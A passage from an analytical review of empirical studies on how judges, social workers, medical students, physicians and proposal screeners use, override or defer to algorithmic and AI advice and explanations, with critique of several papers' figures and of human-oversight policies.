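The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify this 10% reliably, so Angelova and colleagues put judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm in a "low-skill" group and all the others in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group therefore includes more than the best 10%. Its average misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

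The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Police work was the only background that predicted skill, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict skill.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm also had. If the judges had always decided as the model predicted, the two groups would have performed almost equally, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges actually did better than those predictions and the low-skill judges did worse, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

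Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also overreacted when a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime during pretrial release. They cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges hardly changed theirs.

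In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. They were more likely to set conditions such as drug treatment and less likely to demand money for release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence about better-performing judges only suggestive because these comparisons involve few people.

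### Frequent overrides and useful ones

The two studies measured decisions differently, so they do not show that the screeners did better than the judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared the screeners' decisions with a corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, while Angelova and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with what defendants went on to do. The screeners might look worse if their decisions were also compared with actual outcomes.

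But the two groups faced different kinds of error. The screeners had to deal with faulty data, and they had records that contradicted it. The judges had an algorithm that failed mainly because it could not predict how particular people would behave. They generally decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they usually asked the defendant nothing. The report contained some facts that the algorithm did not use, but most judges gave them the wrong weight. An override is likely to help when a person has relevant information that the system lacks and that information reveals the error.

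As with the claims clerk, overrides add accuracy only when more than half of them are correct. If a reviewer overrides a share o of yes-or-no recommendations, and a share v of those overrides is correct, the change in accuracy compared with following all the advice is

o × (2v − 1)

A reviewer who overrides 18% of recommendations raises accuracy by 3.6 percentage points if 60% of those overrides are right, and lowers it by 3.6 points if only 40% are. Overriding twice as often and still being right 40% of the time would double the loss. An employer therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer is improving decisions or making them worse.

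How often people override a score also depends on the consequences they face for doing so. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had supported them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention advice just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Defendant misconduct barely changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

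### Newer field experiments

Child-welfare staff also did well in a randomised trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score summarised a family's past contact with child-welfare services, most of which staff could look up themselves, and left out the new allegation.

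Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small and barely statistically significant improvement (p = 0.046). Yet teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Among families with similar scores, they chose different ones to investigate, and their notes more often mentioned custody, other children and recent changes in the family. Their discussions did not become significantly shorter, so the score seems to have changed what teams looked at without making them look less closely.

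The trial also gives some evidence on the quality of overrides. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, compared with 0.1 when they could. Seeing the score apparently helped teams recognise which high-scoring children they could safely not investigate. Grimon and Mills estimate that people with the score did at least as well as the score alone would have, even on assumptions that favour the algorithm, but the comparison is too imprecise to show that they did better.

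University admissions officers seem to have been influenced even less by an algorithm. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two equally accurate models that predicted admission to a selective American university. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score officers would see. A higher score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

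This result shows that the officers did not pass on arbitrary differences between the models. It does not show that they chose the right students, a question Lee, Alvero and colleagues deliberately avoided because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. Officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same result, and they would have avoided the model's errors but gained nothing from using it.

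### Green's objection to human oversight

Laws often assume that a person in charge of an algorithm will catch its errors. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies have two flaws.

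The first flaw is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, so encouraging more overrides does not solve the problem. The second flaw follows from the first. A reviewer who cannot correct a bad algorithm still makes it seem safe to use, and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame for its harms. The policies could therefore do more harm than no safeguard at all, because without them an agency might have decided not to use the algorithm.

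The policies Green criticises are still common. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says human review is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, citing a White House policy framework and new state legislation. The EU's AI Act also relies on human review for high-risk systems.

The bail study supports Green's claim about ability, at least for the average judge, but the child-welfare studies count against a general version of it. Green treats the Allegheny result as an exception, but the Colorado trial, which used random assignment and hospital records, has since found useful human judgment in similar work. A fully automated hotline would also have acted on every one of Allegheny's faulty scores. This is a good argument against automation, but it does not fully answer Green, who wants agencies to consider whether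 to use an algorithm at all.

Another reply is to specify when oversight can work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes this approach, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer:

- causal power, the ability to change what happens
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the system and the case
- self-control, the ability to act on one's own judgment
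- fitting intentions, a real wish to prevent harm

The bail judges had full causal power, but many fell short on other points. Their knowledge of each defendant was thin, and unrelated crimes and approaching elections swayed their decisions. Most policies can easily grant the power to override. The other three requirements take time, information and suitable incentives, which are harder to provide. Green has himself remarked that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review, in a comment to the *Financial Times* that Hindi (2025) reproduces in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

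Angelova and colleagues conclude instead that no single rule on overrides will suit everyone. A court could let its best judges depart from the algorithm and restrict the others, but it would first have to identify the best judges, and even 37,855 cases were not enough to rank individual judges reliably. Most employers have far less data. The researchers also suggest teaching all judges which facts matter, which would not require a ranking.

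Green proposes shifting from human oversight to institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but the best evidence about overrides comes from systems already in use, and laboratory studies may be a poor substitute. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, notes that experiments with online workers often fail to capture what professionals know and the institutions they work in. An agency can get around this problem with a trial like Colorado's, introducing a score for a random share of cases and comparing the outcomes before it decides whether to use the score for everyone.

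## Medical students given explanations with AI advice

A reviewer is most likely to catch an AI's error when something they know reveals it. An explanation might help by giving the reviewer reasons to check against the case. Explanations are also a common way to raise acceptance, and Yalcinkaya and Bidwell advise employers to be open about how a system reaches its decisions. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave medical students AI advice with or without an explanation. The explanations improved the students' decisions when the advice was right but worsened them when it was wrong.

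### The experiment

The 257 students were in their fourth to sixth years at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each worked through 15 cases, which gave 3,855 decisions. The cases came from a bank of 817 used to teach and examine doctors in China, and each had five possible answers, one of them correct. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the 817 cases correctly. The students had scored 61.7% without help in an earlier stage, so the advice could improve their answers.

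The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups, all of which worked through each case in three steps. Two groups saw a single recommended answer, and the other two saw probabilities, such as 70% for answer B and 30% for answer A. One group in each pair also received a short explanation generated by the AI.

1. The student read the case and divided 100% among the five answers according to how likely each seemed.
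2. The student predicted how much more certain they would be after seeing the advice.
3. The student saw the advice and divided the 100% again.

Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the probability a student gives to the correct answer. A student who first gives answer B a 30% chance, then raises it to 85% after seeing the AI recommend B, has a final accuracy of 85% if B is correct and at most 15% if it is not.

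Students could earn up to 2 yuan for each step. For the first and third, the payment was

2 − Σ(pⱼ − xⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the probability the student gave to answer j, and xⱼ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Under this rule, people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. The students took home 108 yuan (about $15) on average, and their accuracy also determined how much the researchers donated to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

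### Higher average accuracy, fewer errors caught

When the advice was right, explanations raised students' average accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Because the advice was right in about 73% of cases, the overall effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 percentage points

The same measure therefore made students more accurate on average and worse at resisting errors.

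If the effects of explanations with right and wrong advice stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time. With this AI, explanations added 4.6 points to average accuracy when the advice was right and subtracted 1.3 when it was wrong. They would therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is easy to imagine in medicine.

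The loss is less certain than the gain. Each student received wrong advice in four of the 15 cases. If everyone saw the same 15, as the paper's description suggests, the estimated loss comes from only four cases, and other cases might have given a different result. A second analysis in the paper estimated the loss at 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.6. An earlier manuscript, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reported a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 for the same number of students and decisions.

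When the AI gave wrong advice, explanations mainly harmed students who had started with the right answer. Their final accuracy was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Students who had started with a wrong answer had little accuracy to lose. When the AI was right, explanations mainly helped students who had started with a wrong answer, raising their final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%.

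The averages also imply that students started with the right answer in about 60% of the cases the AI got right, but in only about 30% of those it got wrong. The AI tended to fail on questions the students also found hard, which limited how many of its errors they could have caught under any design.

### Fluency taken as evidence

Khanna and colleagues argue that language models write equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, but readers treat a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer is right. They express this in a model of how a student updates a belief. In terms of odds, it is

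new odds = old odds × 4μ/(1 − μ) × e^(λq)

The odds are the odds that the AI's answer is right. μ is the AI's accuracy, and the 4 reflects the assumption that a mistaken AI is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong answers. The last term is the effect of the explanation, where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the student.

With an accuracy of 73%, the advice alone should multiply the odds by about 10.8. A student who gave the AI's answer a 30% chance should therefore raise it to 82%. If an explanation doubles the odds again, the student reaches 90%. A student who gave the AI's answer only a 10% chance would go to 55% without the explanation and 71% with it. This further increase is useful if the AI is right. But if q is as high on average for wrong answers as for right ones, the explanation increases students' confidence in wrong answers just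 as much.

The researchers also used the model in reverse to calculate how accurate a student would have to think the AI was to change their mind as much as they did. They call this implied accuracy. A student who moves from 30% to 85% is acting as if the AI were right 77% of the time. (The paper gives about 85% for this example, but its formula gives 77%.)

| | Implied accuracy without explanation | Implied accuracy with explanation |
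|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Advice was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that students treated AI with explanations as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. That figure covers only cases where the advice was right. In those cases, students who saw no explanation already overrated the AI by 10.9 points, so explanations added about 4 points. Students knew only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so someone who assumed 80% would count as overrating it without ignoring any information.

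Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. With explanations, the probability students gave to the AI's answer rose by an extra 2 points when the advice was right and an extra 8 points when it was wrong. However, students had often already chosen the AI's answer when it was right, which left them less room to move towards it. Explanations raised implied accuracy, which takes the starting point into account, by about the same amount for right and wrong advice. This looks more like a general shift towards saying yes, as in the example of the claims clerk, than a weaker ability to tell good advice from bad.

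Explanations also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty by summing the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete confidence in one answer. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised the average from 0.84 to 0.89. A doctor who feels this certain is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

The experiment is good evidence that explanations moved students towards the AI's answer, but weaker evidence that fluency was the reason. According to the earlier manuscript, explanations for right and wrong advice did not differ significantly in richness, but students were not asked to rate how convincing the explanations were. An explanation of a wrong answer may also contain true facts that seem to support it, and a student could find those facts persuasive even if the AI expressed them badly.

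The content of explanations seems to matter. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied people who read chest X-rays with AI advice, and varied whether the advice and its explanation were correct. Explanations helped when they and the advice were both right or both wrong. Incorrect explanations of right advice reduced performance, while correct explanations given with wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. A visible mistake in an explanation can therefore help people notice wrong advice, but an accurate explanation may hide a mistake in the advice.

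### Why showing probabilities did not help

When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single answer. Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to protect students, since "70% for B" shows that B may be wrong.

| Advice students saw | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong | Accuracy over all cases |
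|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Single answer with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

The researchers suggest that students treat a split such as 70% to 30% as a weak signal, and that an explanation then settles their doubt by giving them a story. Their measure of overreliance fits this account, since explanations seem to have cancelled the caution that probabilities produced. The measure is the share of decisions made on wrong advice in which students acted as if the AI were more than 73% accurate. When students saw probabilities, explanations raised this share from 63.5% to 76.2%. When they saw a single answer, it was already 75.8% without explanations, and adding them hardly changed it.

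Students who saw probabilities were more accurate when the advice was wrong, both with and without explanations, so their larger loss of accuracy does not make probabilities the worse design. They had more accuracy to lose. The 3.5-point difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance, given the standard errors in the paper.

The formats may have differed in the information they gave students as well as in how they expressed doubt. Khanna and colleagues argue that the information was the same, because someone who knows the AI's accuracy can work out the probabilities from a single answer. But students in the probability groups were told to expect two suggested options. When the first was wrong, the second may have been right, which could help explain why these students did better when the advice was wrong.

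The best design depends on whether the goal is high average accuracy or protection against the AI's errors. Students who saw a single answer with an explanation had the highest average accuracy, but they were the least accurate when the advice was wrong. Those who saw probabilities without an explanation were best protected against the AI's errors, though their average accuracy was the lowest. A hospital that chose a design by average accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that protected least against those errors.

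### Differences in competence and confidence

Khanna and colleagues also grouped students by how accurate and how confident their first answers were. The table shows how many percentage points explanations added to or subtracted from each group's accuracy.

| Students' first answers | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 |
| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 |
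| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 |

Students who were confident but often wrong gained the most, about 9.9 points overall. Without an explanation, they were slower than the other groups to accept right advice, perhaps because they preferred their own answers. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, overconfidence also hindered good decisions more than distrust of the AI did. For people like this, an explanation that makes advice more persuasive does what an effort to raise acceptance should do.

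Students who were often right but unsure of themselves lost about 0.7 points overall when they saw explanations. Without explanations, they were the group best able to catch the AI's errors, giving the right answer 22.4% of the time when the AI was wrong. Explanations cut that to 10.0%, weakening their check on an AI they might otherwise have doubted.

These comparisons are exploratory. Using a regression, the researchers confirmed that confident students gained more from explanations of right advice. The extra harm to competent students from wrong advice was not statistically significant, so it is not a good reason for an employer to withhold explanations from anyone.

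### Explaining only some of the advice

Khanna and colleagues propose explaining advice selectively, either only when the AI's confidence is above 85% or only to less competent doctors. They estimate that these policies would raise accuracy by 4.4 and 4.7 percentage points respectively, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of both policies. The estimates appear to be averages over only the cases or doctors that receive an explanation. The confidence rule would apply to 52% of cases, so a gain of 4.4 points in those cases is about 2.3 points across all cases. Similarly, a gain of 4.7 points for half of all doctors is about 2.4 points across all doctors. If this reading is correct, both policies would improve average accuracy less than explaining everything, although they would do less damage when the AI is wrong.

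Explaining advice only when it was right would have a limited effect, raising the average by about 4.6 points (0.73 × 6.3). The paper's figure of 6.3 leaves out the cases in which the AI is wrong. Explaining everything already achieves about 70% of the possible gain. If a system could detect its own errors this well, withholding the wrong answers would be much more useful than withholding the explanations for them.

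GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to when to explain its advice, because it barely distinguished right advice from wrong. The advice was right in 74.4% of cases above the confidence threshold and 73.4% of cases overall, which implies about 72% below the threshold.

Newer models may do better. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical examination questions each and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

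ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ the number in group m. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.127 for GPT-4o, the worst of the six models, and about 0.06 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It varied by medical specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a threshold that suits one department may not suit another.

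Selective explanation also requires the AI to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which a low ECE does not guarantee. An AI that is right 73% of the time and reports 73% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which answers to explain. Even when confidence is higher for right answers, Boie and colleagues point out that if a system withholds low-confidence answers, a rule strict enough to stop most confident errors also withholds many right answers. Using confidence to select explanations would involve the same trade-off.

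Students in each group either always or never saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how doctors would react if explanations were only sometimes given. They might learn that a missing explanation meant the AI was unsure and check more carefully, a benefit the estimates leave out. They might also find unexplained advice harder to check. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that explanations serve other purposes, such as audits, appeals and detecting bias. A policy of giving explanations selectively would have to provide for these in some other way.

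The paper's dollar estimates are not usable. Khanna and colleagues value universal explanation at $1.82 billion a year and explanation for less competent doctors at $2.59 billion. They multiply the gain in accuracy by 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error. For universal explanation, that gives

0.033 × 500,000,000 × $11,000 = $181.5 billion

which is about a hundred times the published figure. Correcting the arithmetic would not make the estimate reliable, because it assumes that a small change in the probabilities students assign to examination answers would prevent the same share of real misdiagnoses worldwide.

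Their sounder proposal is that regulators should require randomised trials of explanations instead of prescribing a particular kind. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret the output. They present the Act as a mandate for universal explanations, but this rule does not obviously require a written argument for each recommendation. In this experiment, such arguments made people more willing to accept the output without making them better at judging it.

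### Physicians and lay people

Medical students know more medicine than the public but have less experience than practising doctors. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published by Xu, Hu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, suggests that experience matters a great deal. In the experiment, nearly 800 participants, including lay people, medical students and primary care physicians, used AI to diagnose skin conditions, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

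DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on lay people who decided whether a mole was cancerous. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong. When they saw only the AI's answer, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by 14.6%. Explanations therefore made the effect of wrong advice worse, as they did for the students in Wuhan. They also often made lay people more confident in their answers, whether or not the AI was right.

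This study provides better evidence that an explanation's style can persuade people without good substance. Lay people often found plausible explanations convincing even when the researchers had deliberately made them poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Lay people still became more accurate on average, but mainly because they deferred to a very good AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong model hurt their performance more than a correct one helped it.

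Physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses, and their accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, whereas in Wuhan they made students more certain of wrong answers. Physicians who can better tell when they might be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist, which helps oversight even if their first diagnosis is no better.

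Lay people and physicians had different tasks, so the gap between them may not be due to expertise alone. Medical students who did the physicians' task are a fairer comparison. They deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Lead author Orson Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. This would explain the Wuhan result, and it casts doubt on Khanna and colleagues' prediction that busy practising doctors would be even more susceptible than students.

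In another trial, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not improve accuracy significantly compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

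Radiologists made more accurate diagnoses when AI advice came with explanations, but apparently not because they caught more of the AI's errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning made correct diagnoses 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they compared only cases in which GPT-4's advice was equally right or wrong in every format.

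When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study agreed with the AI in 30.4% of cases if they saw its reasoning and 30.6% if they did not. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify the AI's errors, but in these cases it neither misled the experienced radiologists nor helped them reject bad advice. When the AI instead listed five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, radiologists agreed with its first choice in 80% of cases where both that choice and its justification were wrong. The size of the difference is uncertain because few cases fell into this category and they were not the same ones for each format. Still, the result is another sign that showing alternatives does not protect people from bad advice when each alternative comes with an argument.

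Experience does not fully protect doctors from deferring to AI. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, particularly if it came with a language model's explanation. The researchers therefore suggest that doctors commit to a diagnosis first. That may be good advice for people who know enough to defend their answer, but the students in Wuhan always recorded their own judgment first, and when the AI was wrong, they still gave the right answer an average final probability of only 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one.

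## Proposal screeners given written reasons by a language model

The medical students in Wuhan answered exam questions with one correct answer each, but many decisions at work are partly matters of taste and often made in a hurry. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested written reasons under those conditions in *The Narrative AI Advantage*. They found that the reasons made people more willing to reject proposals on the AI's advice but did not help them pick better ones.

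### The experiment

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for start-ups with social aims. More than 2,200 applied in 2024. Screeners usually reject about half of the proposals before outside judges read the rest. A proposal has to meet five criteria.

1. It is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. It has reached at least the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the question set by the competition.
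4. It relies on technology.
5. It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

MIT Solve's screeners regard the first and last criteria as subjective and the other three as objective.

Lane and colleagues drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to that year's health competition. They showed GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, examples of past decisions. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasons and gave a percentage chance that the proposal met it. The researchers set the pass mark at 75% so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the proposals, as the organisers wanted. They admit this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28.

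The 228 screeners included 72 "experts", who worked for MIT Solve, reviewed for it or had some other tie to it. The rest were 113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income backgrounds. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI recommendation, a bare recommendation to pass or reject, or a recommendation with reasons. They had two and a half minutes for each proposal and made 3,002 decisions in all.

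### Where the reasons made a difference

The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. Screeners in the first column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often people matched it without being influenced by it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
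| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Reasons raised agreement by only 2 percentage points overall, but by 12 points when GPT-4 advised rejecting a proposal on a subjective criterion. They did not significantly change agreement with the other recommendations.

This pattern makes sense if people accept reasons most readily when they can't check them. A screener can search an application for evidence of a prototype, but nothing in the application can disprove the opinion that it isn't worth a reviewer's time. Screeners also told the researchers that they tended to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear reason to reject it, and GPT-4 gave them a reason.

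The time limit probably strengthened the effect. At an ordinary reading speed, 200 words of reasons for one criterion take about 50 seconds, so the reasons for all five would take about four minutes. Screeners spent the same time on each proposal in all three conditions, so any time they spent on GPT-4's reasons left less for the proposal. People with an afternoon for each one might read both the proposal and the reasons.

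Experts followed recommendations to reject about as readily as the other screeners did, whereas physicians in the skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. But MIT Solve's experts knew the programme, and did not necessarily know more about health care than the students. In a footnote, Lane and colleagues report that screeners who trusted AI more also agreed with its recommendations more. This links the attitude that acceptance surveys measure to actual reliance, though not to the ability to spot errors.

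### From an advantage to a paradox

The researchers' interpretation has changed considerably across several published versions of this study. The title of the 2024 working paper had a question mark after "advantage", but a summary from the researchers' own institution was less cautious. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* said that recommendations with reasons "stood out as particularly effective", because screeners followed them more often. That is evidence that the reasons were persuasive, but they were effective only if the screeners chose better proposals.

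The 2024 paper already contained some evidence on that question. Outside judges had rated the proposals, and screeners who saw the AI's recommendations without reasons selected better-rated proposals than screeners who had no AI or who also saw its reasons. Lane and colleagues mentioned this briefly in their discussion and left it out of the abstract.

A year later, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, used the term "human-AI oversight paradox" for the finding that explanations meant to strengthen people's judgment made them rely on the AI more. In this version, both groups with AI made better decisions than people without it, but screeners given reasons did no better than those given only recommendations. Screeners also followed GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the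 five criteria.

The newest version, from 2026, is even more critical. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations without reasons "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Written reasons also led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have passed. Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced, although nearly half were undergraduates who took part for course credit.

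In all three versions of the paper, adding reasons never led to better decisions than a bare recommendation. People who saw reasons did better than people with no AI in the 2025 version, but apparently not in the 2026 one. All three versions report the same number of screeners and proposals, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers measured quality. It is therefore safer to conclude that the reasons did not help than that they cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

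The researchers also changed their view of how reasons affect scrutiny. In 2024 they recorded mouse clicks and found that, when GPT-4 gave reasons for an objective rejection, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. They took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. By 2026, according to Wright, they had concluded that reasons work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The click data don't establish which view is right, because a screener who already disagrees with a recommendation may click around to find grounds for disagreeing.

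### Good proposals that GPT-4 rejected

The best measure of oversight in this experiment is how often screeners overruled GPT-4 when it advised rejecting a proposal that experts rated highly. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners did so about 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and about 40% of the time when they also saw GPT-4's reasons.

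This is a dramatic fall, but it probably concerns very few proposals. Across all 28 recommended rejections, screeners overruled GPT-4 about 40% of the time with a bare recommendation and 35% with reasons, a fall of only 5 points. Let w be the share of those rejections that were wrong, and d the fall in overrides when the rejection was right. Then

0.40w + d(1 − w) ≈ 0.05

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version, reports that reasons also led screeners to pass fewer weak proposals. That suggests d is not negative, in which case w is at most 0.05/0.40, or one in eight. Ayoubi's figures would then describe no more than three or four proposals, and a different three or four might have shown a much smaller fall.

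If the figures are roughly right, they matter even more for MIT Solve's usual procedure, in which two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. A second screener is a much weaker safeguard when the same written reasons persuade both, because a wrong rejection goes unnoticed if both follow it. If the two judge independently, the chance that both follow it is 4% with bare recommendations (0.2 × 0.2) and 36% with reasons (0.6 × 0.6).

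Rejecting a good proposal is probably the more serious mistake here, because nobody looks at it again and it loses its chance of a $10,000 prize and nine months of support. If a weak proposal passes, it takes up some of an outside judge's time, but the judge can still reject it. The balance may be different elsewhere. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that reasons that make people more cautious could be useful in fraud detection or quality control.

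However, a rejection counts as "wrong" in this study only because a panel, which Okoone says had four experts, disagreed with it. Lane and colleagues point out that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. Screeners without AI passed 68% of the proposals, although the organisers wanted to pass fewer than half, so MIT Solve might have welcomed some of the extra rejections that the panel counted as mistakes. Later success would be a better standard, but nobody learns how a rejected company would have done with the prize, which is the same problem the bail researchers faced.

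GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer factual mistakes, such as about whether a company has a prototype, but it might be no better at predicting which proposals a particular panel will like. It would probably also write more convincing reasons when it was wrong.

### More persuasive explanations

Before these experiments, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had already reported that explanations made people accept more wrong AI recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed their law-school experiment, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites their work. With a language model, a designer can also make an explanation as persuasive as they like.

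Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, deliberately varied this persuasiveness. They recruited 320 people online, who each made 20 decisions with advice from GPT-4o. Half used census facts such as age and education to judge whether a person's income was above a threshold. The others used facts such as study time and the parents' education to judge whether a student had passed a course. The correct answers were known, so every decision could be scored, which was not possible in the MIT Solve experiment. Participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

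The researchers randomly assigned people to see GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations were similar in length and difficulty. GPT-4o was right for roughly 67–69% of the students and 72–76% of the census cases.

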